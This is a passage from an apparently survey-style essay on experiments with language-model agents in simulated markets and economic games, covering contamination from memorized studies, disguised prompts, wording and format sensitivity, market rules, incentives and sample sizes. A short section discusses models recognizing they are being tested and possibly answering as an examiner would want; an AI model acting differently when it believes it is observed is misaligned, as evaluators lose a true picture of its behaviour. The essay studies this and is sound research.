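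In another version, every agent received eight comments per round with the claim that the signal overstated the value by 25 to 30 percent. Pricing errors in markets made up only of AI agents were then five to seven times as large as in markets made up only of random traders. Depending on the model, 42 to 68 percent of the agents' orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

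This is a good demonstration of the danger of shared misinformation, but it doesn't show that the models' similarity caused the failure. The comments also included advice to trade on the lower estimate, so even unrelated models would have failed together if they had all followed it. Giving the false comments to only some of the agents could show how far the others can correct the price.

### When does an outcome belong to the group?

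Correlated agents can produce a striking group result without influencing one another. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) criticize research on groups of language models for neglecting the difference between correlation and influence. They examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behavior, which a group shows but its members alone do not. Only a few of the papers defined a clear way to measure it, and most described the episodes their authors found most notable. La Malfa and colleagues also argue that several systems described as multi-agent do little more than take a majority vote among separate answers.

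Market experiments avoid the first criticism, since prices and efficiency are numbers, but not always the second. For instance, counting the separate answers of the language-model investors in the European Central Bank's fund experiment is closer to running a survey than running a market. In the markets that Ross and colleagues ran with accurate information, the agents did affect one another through the price. Even so, one trait of the individual agents, how much they traded for each dollar of mispricing, explained which of the three models priced the asset best.

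*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer group effect. In its game, randomly paired agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents.

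Testing one agent with no history would often have failed to predict which word a group settled on. Four models had nearly identical initial tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome still follows from how individual agents respond to what they have seen, so researchers can predict it if they measure those responses as well as the first choice.

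Researchers can isolate the effect of interaction in a market by keeping an agent the same and changing its partners, for example by replacing them with a recording. In the forecasting market, an agent from a bubble-prone model could receive the prices of an earlier, calm market one period at a time, with no way to influence them. If it kept predicting steep rises, the tendency would come from the agent. If it predicted stable prices, the bubbles in live markets would depend on forecasts feeding back into the price. Saxena and colleagues did a short version of this test when they showed each model the same six past prices.

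The other version uses scripted partners. For example, a GPT-5.4 buyer could trade in a double auction where every other trader bids at random. If it still raised its bid by one cent at a time, the habit would be its own. If it traded promptly, the standstill in the original markets would have come from GPT-5.4 agents waiting for one another. Gjerstad and Shachat describe similar markets in which human buyers faced programmed sellers that learned from past offers. In the steadiest period, prices varied only about a twentieth as much as they typically do among random traders.

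Both versions should use the same prompt as the live market. An agent told that its partners are recordings or programs might behave differently for that reason alone.

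## Have the models already read about these experiments?

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes the experiment. Economists have published the instructions, solutions and human results of most of these markets, and language models' training data probably includes them, a problem called contamination. In the most direct test so far, several of the larger models identified the 2008 forecasting experiment from its instructions, but the smaller ones did not. This is good reason to think that AI bubbles weren't copied from people, but some models may have held the price at 60 partly because they already knew the answer.

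### Four kinds of prior knowledge

A model may have learned an experiment's instructions, its theoretical solution, its results with human participants, or a lot of economics in general. Each kind of knowledge would affect a market differently.

Having seen the instructions before has little effect by itself, since every participant receives them. But familiar wording can lead a model to recall what else it has learned about the study. An agent that remembers the theoretical solution can give it without working anything out, which makes the market look more rational than the agents are. If agents instead imitate the human results they remember, the market looks more human than it is.

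In the forecasting market, theory allows a constant price of 60, but people produced huge bubbles. People also depart from theory in public goods games, where they give more than it predicts. Contamination can therefore affect results in different ways. A small bubble could come from agents that know nothing about the experiment, or from agents that remember both the theoretical solution and the bubbles. Even a market that looks nothing like the human one could be contaminated, because the agents may remember the solution.

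In a double auction, people trade near the equilibrium price, as theory predicts. In the AI double auctions of Struski and colleagues, that price was $2.00, and an agent that remembered Smith's article could have offered it from the start. Prices never settled there, so if the models had read the article, it didn't help them much.

AI agents trained on reports of the human experiments won't necessarily imitate the human participants. For example, agents trading shares may have been trained on reports that laboratory bubbles burst, and so may sell early and keep the bubble small.

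Knowing general economics is different from remembering the experiment, because that knowledge also applies elsewhere. A model that calculates the price of 60 in the forecasting market from the dividend and the interest rate is reasoning from its instructions, even if it learned the method from a textbook. A human participant who had taken a finance course could do the same. The answer is leakage only if the model gives it because it remembers the experiment.

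We can't tell from a single forecast of 60 which of these happened, but we could by changing the numbers. With a dividend of 4 and an interest rate of 8 percent, the share is worth 50, so a model that still forecasts 60 must be recalling that number from its training data. To check their results, Saxena and colleagues varied the models' temperature, the agents' memory and the definition of a bubble, but they kept the original dividend and interest rate.

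### Which models recognized the forecasting market

The models received the original instructions, so they could easily have recognized the study. To check for this, Saxena and colleagues first searched the agents' written justifications for about thirty telltale words and phrases, including the original researchers' names, the title of their article, and terms such as "learning to forecast" and "experimental subjects".

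They then showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from. In separate requests, they asked for the main result and for the approximate peak price, given that bubbles form. They asked each model each question five times. The last column of the table repeats the earlier result for markets in which the model played every trader.

| Model | Used telltale words | Named the study | Gave the main result | Knew the bubble's height | Its own markets |
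|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Bubble in every run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Price of 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | No | Yes | Yes | No | Price very near 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No bubble, small errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | No | Price of 60 |
| The ten other models | No | No | No | No | Four formed bubbles, six did not |

The word search was a poor test of whether a model knew the study. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 never used any of the listed words in their justifications, but both could name the article and its authors when asked. The search can also flag a model wrongly, because "human", "documented" and "rational expectations" are ordinary terms in economics. o3 used "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 justifications, mostly when considering how to maximize its earnings, and used Hommes's name only once or twice.

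Direct questions are better, but a model could correctly answer the second one, about the study's main result, without remembering the study. One accepted answer was that prices and predictions "often diverge persistently from fundamental values", which an economist who had never heard of the study might guess from the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have guessed too, since it gave the main result but couldn't name the study.

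The models generally predicted that bubbles would peak at 100 to 300, although several bubbles in the human experiments had come close to 1,000. Their answers seemed to reflect knowledge of the study's subject but not of its details, such as the hidden limit on forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues also count Gemini 3 Flash's citing of the price formula as leakage. That is plausible for a model that could name the study, but the formula is standard in finance, so a model that knows finance well could have worked out most of it from the instructions.

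### Did the knowledge shape the prices?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't drive the models' core behavior. Their reasons are that no model could correctly state the height of the bubbles, and that none reproduced the human results exactly. Most diverged sharply from those results.

There is good reason to doubt that the models copied human bubbles. Of the five models that formed bubbles, only o3 showed any knowledge of the study. Qwen3-14B, whose markets most resembled the human ones, showed none. It also stopped forming bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning, although this didn't change its training data.

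The argument is much weaker for the calm markets, because a model that remembered the solution would forecast 60 and so would also fail to reproduce the human results. All three models that held the price at or very near 60 could at least state the study's main result, and none of the ten models without signs of leakage consistently held it there. We would expect this pattern if knowing the study helped models hold the price near 60.

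We would also expect this if capable models were better both at valuing a share and at remembering articles. Recognition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. o3 showed knowledge of the study but formed a bubble in every run, so knowledge wasn't enough to keep the price at 60. Knowledge wasn't necessary either, because Qwen3-32B showed none and still settled on the fundamental value in some runs.

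The data don't show how much prior knowledge helped the other models. Researchers could find out by adding knowledge to a model that lacks it. For example, they could give Qwen3-14B a summary of the theoretical solution in some markets and a summary of the bubbles seen in human experiments in others. If the first summary removed the bubbles and the second made them larger, that would show that prior knowledge can move prices in both directions in this market.

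Saxena and colleagues are more cautious about using the models as stand-ins for people. They see o3's knowledge of the study as a reason not to treat its bubbles as evidence about human behavior. Qwen3-14B's resemblance to people doesn't have this problem.

### The good student and the bad student

Horton and colleagues think that memorization is not always harmful. They compare a language model to a student preparing for an exam in game theory. A bad student memorizes that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and cannot answer when the exam changes the payoffs. A good student memorizes what an equilibrium is (a set of strategies in which everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else) and can find the equilibrium of a game they have never seen. Horton and colleagues believe that language models are often more like the good student.

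They argue that models behave differently from people even in experiments the models have almost certainly read about. In a set of simple games published by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in 2002, one person chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. When given no persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leaned towards the larger total payoff, and Llama 3 towards the larger payoff for itself. None matched the human choices well, so the models weren't reciting the human results. But as in the forecasting market, they may still have used the theory.

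They also tested whether their results for the price of snow shovels depended on using the famous example. GPT-4 wrote ten versions with other goods and events, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday, and ten more that were meant to produce different answers. In both sets, agents with left-leaning personas still judged price rises more harshly than those with right-leaning ones. We would expect this result from good-student knowledge, but GPT-4 wrote the new versions as well as answering them, so they may have been more familiar to it than they seem.

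Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) offer evidence for the bad student in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. They used a little-known game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player gets the amount they ask for, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one shekel less than the other player. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects the other to reason this way and ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number a player chooses shows how many steps ahead they are thinking.

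People typically ask for 17, which is three steps. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, which is one step or none, and no model's distribution of choices resembled that of people. The beauty contest, a much better-known game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, tests the same ability. Other researchers had found that language models think at least as many steps ahead as people do in that game.

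Gao and colleagues tested whether familiarity might explain the difference by asking each model 100 times to write out the instructions of both games. The models got the beauty contest right 75 to 100 percent of the time, but no model got the shekel game right more than 2.9 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that models look human in classic games partly because they repeat what they have read.

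The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. It involves only two games, and they differ in more than fame. Some models also misread the shekel game, including two Claude 3 models that thought the bonus was for asking for one shekel more than the other player. An agent that misunderstands the rules will play badly whether or not it has seen the game before. And a model that can recite the instructions of the beauty contest may not remember how people played it.

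Another part of the study gives better evidence, because Gao and colleagues changed what the models knew. When they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the article that introduced the shekel game, the models' choices moved closer to the human ones but remained clearly different. They also trained GPT-4o further on the original participants' choices and reasons, after which its answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Knowing the human results can therefore make a model look more human in that experiment, but this doesn't show that it would play a new game as people do. Both methods expose a model to the results far more intensely than a few copies of an article among trillions of words of training text, so ordinary contamination probably has a smaller effect.

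How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the agents are the subject of study, their general knowledge of economics is part of what the researcher wants to measure, just as it would be with a professional trader. Knowledge that helps only in that particular experiment is a problem. The argument of Horton and colleagues holds for a model that has learned general economics, but results from the original experiment don't show whether the model applied that knowledge or remembered the experiment.

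### Can interaction rule out memory?

The share market raises the same question, because textbooks and articles have described laboratory bubbles for decades. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that the models' training text includes accounts of the 1988 bubble experiments and descriptions of the biases they tested for. They don't claim to settle whether the agents' biases come from the agents' own thinking or from reproducing familiar patterns, but they give three reasons to doubt that mimicry is the whole explanation.

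Market patterns such as the link between excess demand and later price changes need many interacting agents, so no single agent could have written them into its answers. Individual agents could still be drawing on memory, however. If each had learned from its reading to buy when prices rise, their combined trades could produce a familiar-looking bubble. The link between excess demand and price changes also appears in markets of near-random programs, which have read nothing.

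Second, bubbles grew when the prompt encouraged trend-following and shrank when it discouraged extrapolation. Ouyang and Sui find this hard to reconcile with rote repetition. It shows that the agents weren't replaying one fixed price path, but a model trained on many descriptions of bubbles would also be able to chase a trend when told to.

Their third reason is that the models' results ranged from almost perfect pricing to severe bubbles, which they take as evidence against a universal template. But models also differ in what they were trained on and how much of it they retain, so one might reproduce the textbook solution and another the textbook bubble.

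Ouyang and Sui add that the distinction matters little for financial stability, since the mispricing is real either way. That is correct within their market, but the origin of a bias matters for predicting behavior in other markets. A general tendency to follow trends should carry over to an unfamiliar setting, while a habit tied to a well-known experiment may not.

They didn't ask the models to identify the experiment. The question would have been easy to add, but less informative than in the forecasting market because their prompt already contained the solution.

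### Disguises

The most common remedy is to keep an experiment's rules but change the story. The standard prompt in the public goods experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues began by telling agents that they were taking part in "a public goods game", so models didn't have to recognize the game from its rules. The researchers also wrote a version about a community project, in which members make investments and join an "independent" or an "accountable" group. They ran this version once on each of two models.

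Llama 3.3 gave nearly 19 of its 20 tokens under either description. For o1-mini, the share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 to 46 percent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the description didn't significantly alter the models' core behavior, and o1-mini did remain much less generous than Llama 3.3. But a drop of about a third is large enough to justify more than one run.

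The drop would make sense if the game's name had reminded o1-mini of the theoretical solution. In the standard version, agents whose cooperation collapsed, notably those running on o1-mini, often justified their contributions in game-theoretic terms. A classifier found such reasoning in about 36 percent of their justifications, compared with 4 percent among agents that became more cooperative. But the new story also mentioned a community, which may encourage generosity even in a model that has never read about public goods games. Testing a neutral version that only left out the name would separate these explanations.

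A model that knew the experiment could also have recognized it despite the disguise, which kept the payment formula, the reward and punishment tokens, and even the abbreviations SI and SFI. In the original prompt, these stood for "sanctioning institution" and "sanction-free institution".

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, removed the story altogether. In this project from a US high school, five small open-weight models chose between blue and yellow for 100 rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a prisoner or a dilemma. When partners changed between rounds, the models cooperated between 50 and 100 percent of the time, whereas people had cooperated 28.5 percent.

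We can't tell whether the colors made any difference, because Gao and Raffo didn't run an openly labelled version for comparison. The prompt still listed the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and anyone who knows the game could recognize it from those. The colors came from published human experiments, so a model's training data could have included the color version as well.

Researchers who disguise a game with a new story should therefore test whether the model still recognizes it. If the model can name the game, the disguise has failed. Otherwise, researchers can compare its behavior in the disguised and original versions, preferably using several stories so that the result doesn't depend on a single word.

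### New numbers

Changing the numbers is a stronger test than changing the story, but only if the new numbers change the right answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier, the cost and effect of punishment, and the number of tokens. Llama 3.3 kept giving most of its tokens, and o1-mini kept giving little. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time with the original multiplier of 1.6, 76 percent with 1.2, and 90 percent with 2.5. They again ran each change only once, so it is impossible to tell whether these differences reflect a real pattern.

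These changes show that the difference between the two models doesn't depend on one set of numbers. But they can't show whether o1-mini was reasoning or remembering. A player who cares only about their own tokens should give nothing at any of these multipliers, so a model that had memorized "free-ride" would make the same choice as one that had worked it out.

Setting the multiplier in a public goods game above the number of players would expose an agent that relies on a remembered answer. In a group of four with a multiplier of 5, each token put into the pot returns 1.25 tokens to the player who gave it, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. An agent that keeps its tokens when told to maximize its earnings is following a remembered rule, or at least not doing the arithmetic. The constant-value share market could be similarly altered by changing the dividend, the interest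 rate and the buyback price together.

If researchers change the numbers in an experiment, the old human results no longer apply exactly. New numbers work best for testing whether agents can solve the problem. To compare agents with people under the new numbers, researchers would usually need to run the human experiment again.

### Experiments the model can't have read

Another approach is to use experiments published after a model's training data ends. Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in December 2023. They chose 15 well-cited field experiments from marketing and information systems, and five from 2024, after checking that those five were not online before the cutoff.

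In one mode, the model read a description of each experiment and chose among three conclusions: the actual one, its reverse, and no relationship. In the other, it played the participants, and the researchers checked whether the effect went in the right direction.

| | 15 older experiments | 5 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the conclusion | 66% | 60% |
| Playing the participants | 48% | 67% |

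Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization probably doesn't seriously threaten their method, but five experiments are too few to support much of a conclusion. When the model picked conclusions, its scores on the new experiments ranged from 10 to 100 percent, so replacing one experiment could have turned the small drop into a rise. The improvement when it played the participants can't be due to memory, so scores can change that much for other reasons, such as how hard the chosen experiments are.

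Using experiments run after a model's training cutoff also excludes only some of what the model might know. The new human results can't be in its training data, but the theoretical solution might be, since a public goods game run last month has the same solution as one from the 1980s. The human results also don't stay new. The experiments from 2024 were new to GPT-4 Turbo, but they may well be in the training data of later models.

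An unpublished design would also keep the solution from the models, provided that it isn't an old game with new labels. But the researcher would have to work out the theory and run the experiment on people before publishing anything, losing much of the advantage of a ready-made human baseline. Once the design was published, later models could learn it. Gao and colleagues picked the shekel game because few models seemed to know it, and they warn that their results could change as soon as a model memorizes the game or their article about it.

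Articles about AI market experiments often print the full prompts, along with tables of how each model behaved. A model trained on those articles could learn what language models are expected to do in the experiment, as well as what people did. Researchers can slow this down by publishing the method for generating markets but keeping the particular numbers and stories private until after testing.

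### Knowing that it is an experiment

A model may recognize that it is in an experiment even if it has never read about that particular study. The instructions were written for people in a laboratory, and copying them into a prompt preserves clues such as rounds, points and payment rules. o3 often referred to a laboratory, which suggests that at least this model recognized it was in an experiment.

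Human participants know they are in an experiment, so the comparison with them needn't be unfair if a model recognizes this too. Recognition matters more for predicting how the same model would handle a real order to buy or sell, because an agent that takes the task for a test might look for the answer an examiner would want.

We found no market experiment from 2026 that measures whether agents behave differently when they recognize the test. The nearest evidence comes from a forecasting market that Gemini 3 Flash shared with five Qwen3-14B agents. Saxena and colleagues found that Gemini didn't assume the famous bubble would occur, even though it had knowledge of the study. But nobody has run the same agent without that knowledge, so we can't tell what difference the knowledge made.

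The forecasting market would be a convenient place to measure this. Researchers could present the same numbers and payment rule as an ordinary request from a pension fund in one version and as a laboratory exercise in another. They could ask each agent in a separate request after the last period whether it thought the task was real, since asking earlier would plant the suspicion they are trying to measure.

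## Do the results survive changes in wording, memory and incentives?

An experimenter can tell an agent in a forecasting market that it works for a pension fund, rather than that it is in a laboratory, without changing any of the numbers in the setup. Even such small changes in wording can alter the result. In one two-player game, turning two sentences of instructions into bullet points cut cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents from 98 to 23 percent but barely affected another model. Most market experiments on AI agents have used one wording and a few runs, so it is unclear which of their results depend on such details.

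### Prose, bullets and tables

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim based on a simulation should be no stronger than the checks it has passed. In a robustness audit, the researcher varies details of the setup to see whether the conclusion holds. Their main example is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

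The experiments varied three details, one at a time. The agent's persona was a strategic player who maximizes its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, and this was written as prose, bullet points or a small table. The description of the game used standard terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk. The history of play was shown as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

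The next table uses figures from a fuller follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. Each version had 30 runs.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
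| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.48 points less per round when their persona was written in bullets instead of prose, a drop equal to about half the payoff for mutual cooperation. A researcher who tested only one version would have called the model either very cooperative or mostly selfish.

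When GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperates, agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the prose persona. This is the largest gap one would expect, because always defecting against this program earns 5 points per round and always cooperating earns 3. So the prose agents almost never exploited the program, although their persona told them to look for exploitable patterns.

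Ye and colleagues treat the three personas as equivalent, but they differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the bullets include a separate command to "Stay strategic and competitive". Putting the original phrases into bullets unchanged would show whether the layout alone matters. Few researchers would have expected either change to have such a large effect.

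In three of the four models, changing the prompt's format affected cooperation more when the model played against a copy of itself than when it played against simple programs. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four such programs, and by 75 points against its copy. DeepSeek's cooperation changed less against its copy. Three of the four programs ignore what the agent does, while a copy can respond to a defection by defecting too. Testing agents one at a time can therefore understate how much a prompt will change a group's behavior.

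The format of the history mattered least, but the test may have been too easy to reveal an effect. It used the prose persona, and GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated with that persona, so most histories were probably unbroken records of cooperation in any format. The test also varied only the format of the history, not how much of it an agent could see. In the forecasting markets of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, GPT-4's prices settled only if agents could reread their reasoning from several past periods.

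Changing the description of a game can also change its meaning. In the risk version, cooperation was described as "safer but vulnerable", even though a cooperator can end up with nothing and a defector always gets at least 1 point. Ye and colleagues therefore don't expect identical results across descriptions, and ask researchers to state which description a claim applies to.

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) presented a one-round prisoner's dilemma as thousands of short stories about politics, business and social life. GPT-4o cooperated 59 percent of the time, whether the stories were set in the real world or an imaginary one. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98 percent of the time in real-world settings and 37 percent in imaginary ones. Other kinds of story must have shifted the opposite way, so a stable average can hide large swings. Another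 language model wrote the stories and left out the payoffs, so some of the swings may come from stories that changed the game itself.

### Rules hidden in the software

A program that runs a market also sets who acts when, what they see and when a round ends. These choices are market rules, like the turn limit in Struski and colleagues' double auctions, even if they look like programming details. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much they matter by changing only the rules and keeping the traders' values and costs constant.

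Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per round, and the best three trades would produce a total gain of 120. The table shows the percentage of this gain that the agents achieved, averaged over ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rule.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
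|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

Gemini was the best of the four models in the call market and in bargaining, but by far the worst in the double auction. A benchmark that used only one of these trading rules would give a misleading ranking.

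The rules also limit what even perfect traders could earn. If every random pair traded whenever both sides could gain, the group would earn 101.25 per round on average, or 84 percent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 percent in bargaining was therefore close to this limit, and the four models together earned about two-thirds of what was possible.

Markets with the same name can have different rules. In Chupilkin's double auction, each agent acted once per round, in random order, so the first to act had no offer to accept. In the double auction of Struski and colleagues, each agent had about 14 chances to act on average. We would therefore learn little about the models by comparing efficiency between the two markets.

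The division of the gains also depended on the rules. Buyers took 84 percent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but only 14 percent when buyers posted them. In both markets, the side that set the prices offered terms that were too generous, so neither result shows that the models are better at buying or at selling.

Economists run market experiments partly to compare trading rules, so sensitivity to those rules isn't a flaw in itself. It becomes a problem when a study doesn't report the rules or attributes their effects to the model.

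### Which laboratory practices matter

Wang and colleagues tested how common experimental practices affect GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one set of tasks, an agent divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times at changing exchange rates. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistent its choices were with each other. In the other set, agents made single decisions in well-known games, including a public goods game.

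Asking for all 25 choices in one request instead of one at a time cut Qwen's consistency score from 0.98 to 0.74 when the choices involved risk. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Offering a list of 21 options instead of asking for a number also made the small models less consistent. In the games, the list significantly changed the average decision in 11 of 20 comparisons, and it affected all four models.

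The effect of assigning a persona can depend on the task. Personas such as "an elderly decision maker" had no significant effect on consistency, but they changed about 36 percent of the comparisons in the games, and only 12.5 percent in the public goods game.

Wang and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to consistency. They tested agents that decided alone, so the finding may not carry over to markets.

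### Goals without pay

Economists pay participants because induced value depends on three conditions, which Wang and colleagues list. Participants must always prefer more of the reward to less (monotonicity), the reward must depend on their actions (salience), and it must outweigh their other motives, such as avoiding effort (dominance).

A prompt that says "maximize your profit" can meet the second condition, because the program calculates each agent's profit from its actions. Whether the prompt meets the other two is less clear. The agent has no use for the money, so it prefers more only as far as it follows the instruction. That instruction competes with the rest of the prompt and with habits from training, and the researcher can't make profit outweigh them by raising the pay.

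When Wang and colleagues multiplied the hypothetical payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's consistency in the risk task fell from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80. The larger numbers seem to have made the task harder for the model instead of acting as a stronger incentive.

Removing the payment rule and asking agents to choose what they liked most had almost no effect on consistency. Wang and colleagues suspect that hypothetical pay matters little to language models. But consistency is a poor test of this, because an agent that always put 50 points in each account would get a perfect score while ignoring the exchange rates.

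*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a simulated stock market. Each agent had a short description of its role, such as "You are a momentum trader who follows price trends." The agents took prices and dividends into account, but they kept to their roles even when this lost them money. In slides on the study, Lopez-Lira writes that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so".

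However, some of the role descriptions never mentioned profit, and the example prompt in the slides ended with a request for a decision "based on your trading strategy". An agent that lost money by trading with the trend was following its instructions. The experiment shows that a role can replace a profit motive, but not which one an agent would put first if its prompt clearly included both.

A general goal may also be a weak instruction. When Hansen and Lee gave their agents a persona that maximizes its payoff, herding changed little, but telling the agents round by round when to herd had a large effect. Lopez-Lira notes in an early draft that models differ in how they interpret goals such as "maximize end of period wealth". Other motives can also easily override a general goal. Alicia Vidler studied a simulated financial market in which giving the agents even a slight aversion to trading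 stopped all trade.

A good reply to the incentive objection is that people who deploy AI agents also give them their goals in words. In studies of the agents themselves, a written goal is therefore a realistic replacement for cash. The reply doesn't help researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people, because people in a laboratory want the money for themselves.

In studies of the agents themselves, a low score may mean that the agents traded badly or that they weren't pursuing profit. A simple check is to let an agent sell the same unit for either $2.00 or $2.10, with nothing else at stake. If it doesn't choose $2.10, the instruction to pursue profit hasn't worked.

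### What three or six runs can show

Studies of AI markets often report three to ten runs per condition. If a model never forms a bubble in that many runs, it may still do so fairly often. Suppose that each run has the same independent probability *p* of a bubble. The chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence (one-sided), is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

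*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all without a bubble | Highest compatible bubble rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Saxena and colleagues ran six forecasting markets with GPT-4.1 and found no bubbles, but six markets are too few to rule out a bubble rate above one third. The size of the price movements can also help in estimating that rate. If the price stays at exactly 60 in all six runs, frequent bubbles are much less likely than if it often comes close to the threshold for a bubble.

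Results from only a few runs can be misleading. The six-model mixture of Saxena and colleagues formed bubbles in 26 of 50 runs. If the true rate is 52 percent, a study with three runs has about a 25 percent chance of getting the same outcome every time, and might conclude that the mixture always or never forms bubbles. With six runs, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

Small samples also make robustness checks unreliable. Suppose a market forms a bubble in none of six runs with one prompt and in three of six runs with another. If the prompts had the same effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The second prompt would need to produce bubbles in at least five of its six runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Finding no significant effect of a new wording in so few runs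 is therefore weak evidence that the result is robust.

### Repeating an experiment elsewhere

Even audits can be hard to repeat. Both papers by Ye and colleagues include a simulation in which 100 agents post and reply on a social network. In the May paper, GPT-5.2 agents interacted significantly more with like-minded agents when their feeds were longer, while how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the October paper, activity had a significant effect and feed length did not.

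Both papers used 30 runs per condition, but the effect of longer feeds on an index of how much agents interact with like-minded agents fell from 0.030 in the earlier paper to 0.001 in the later one. The later paper used stricter statistics, which could explain why an effect is no longer significant but not why it shrank, so something in the runs or the measurement must have changed.

A company can also change a model that outsiders reach only through its servers, so Chupilkin warns that exact reruns of the market experiment may give different results. Only Claude's name, of the four model names recorded in that study, includes a release date. The other three, such as "gpt-5", don't show exactly which version answered. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models and keeping a copy.

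Fixing a model's settings makes its answers more repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical. Wang and colleagues recommend using the default temperature and a fixed random seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. Default temperatures differ between models, from 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 1 for GPT-4o, so studies should report the value they used. Even if a model always picks the most likely next word, small numerical differences between graphics processors can change its answer, and in a market one changed bid can affect every later price.

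Another laboratory should therefore try to reproduce the share of runs with a bubble, or the average efficiency and its spread, rather than the same sequence of prices. Human experiments work the same way, since a replication uses different people. To make this possible, a study needs to fix and report:

- the exact version of each model, the dates of the requests, and the temperature and other settings;
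- every prompt in full, including the history as an agent saw it in a later round;
- the trading rules as the program applied them, including who could act when and what ended a round;
- how the program handled unusable answers, and how many there were;
- the outcome of every run, along with the orders and messages that produced it.

How researchers handle unusable answers can bias a result. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues allowed one retry and then counted an unusable answer as a defection, while Wang and colleagues discarded such answers and asked again. A model that often broke the required format would look more selfish under Ye and colleagues' procedure.

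Ye and colleagues also recommend that researchers decide before seeing the results which details to vary and how large a change would undermine the claim. Suppose researchers want to show that a model forms bubbles in fewer than one in ten forecasting markets with every combination of three goal wordings and two history formats. They would need at least 29 bubble-free runs of each of the six combinations, or 174 markets for that one model. By comparison, Saxena and colleagues ran 188 single-model markets across all fifteen of their models.

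Ye and colleagues accept that few laboratories have the resources to test everything. They would require less testing for an exploratory study than for one meant to guide policy, and would start with the details most likely to change the conclusion.

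## What does a good score show about AI agents in real use?

If a model passes every check in a robustness audit and never forms a bubble in a forecasting market, that is a good result for anyone who wants accurate prices, but a failure for a researcher who wants a substitute for human participants, because people do form bubbles. In either case, the result doesn't show how the model behaves when it books appointments or shares a budget with other people's agents. In the studies closest to real use, groups of AI agents often did badly, mostly for reasons that standard market experiments leave out.

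### When the yardsticks disagree

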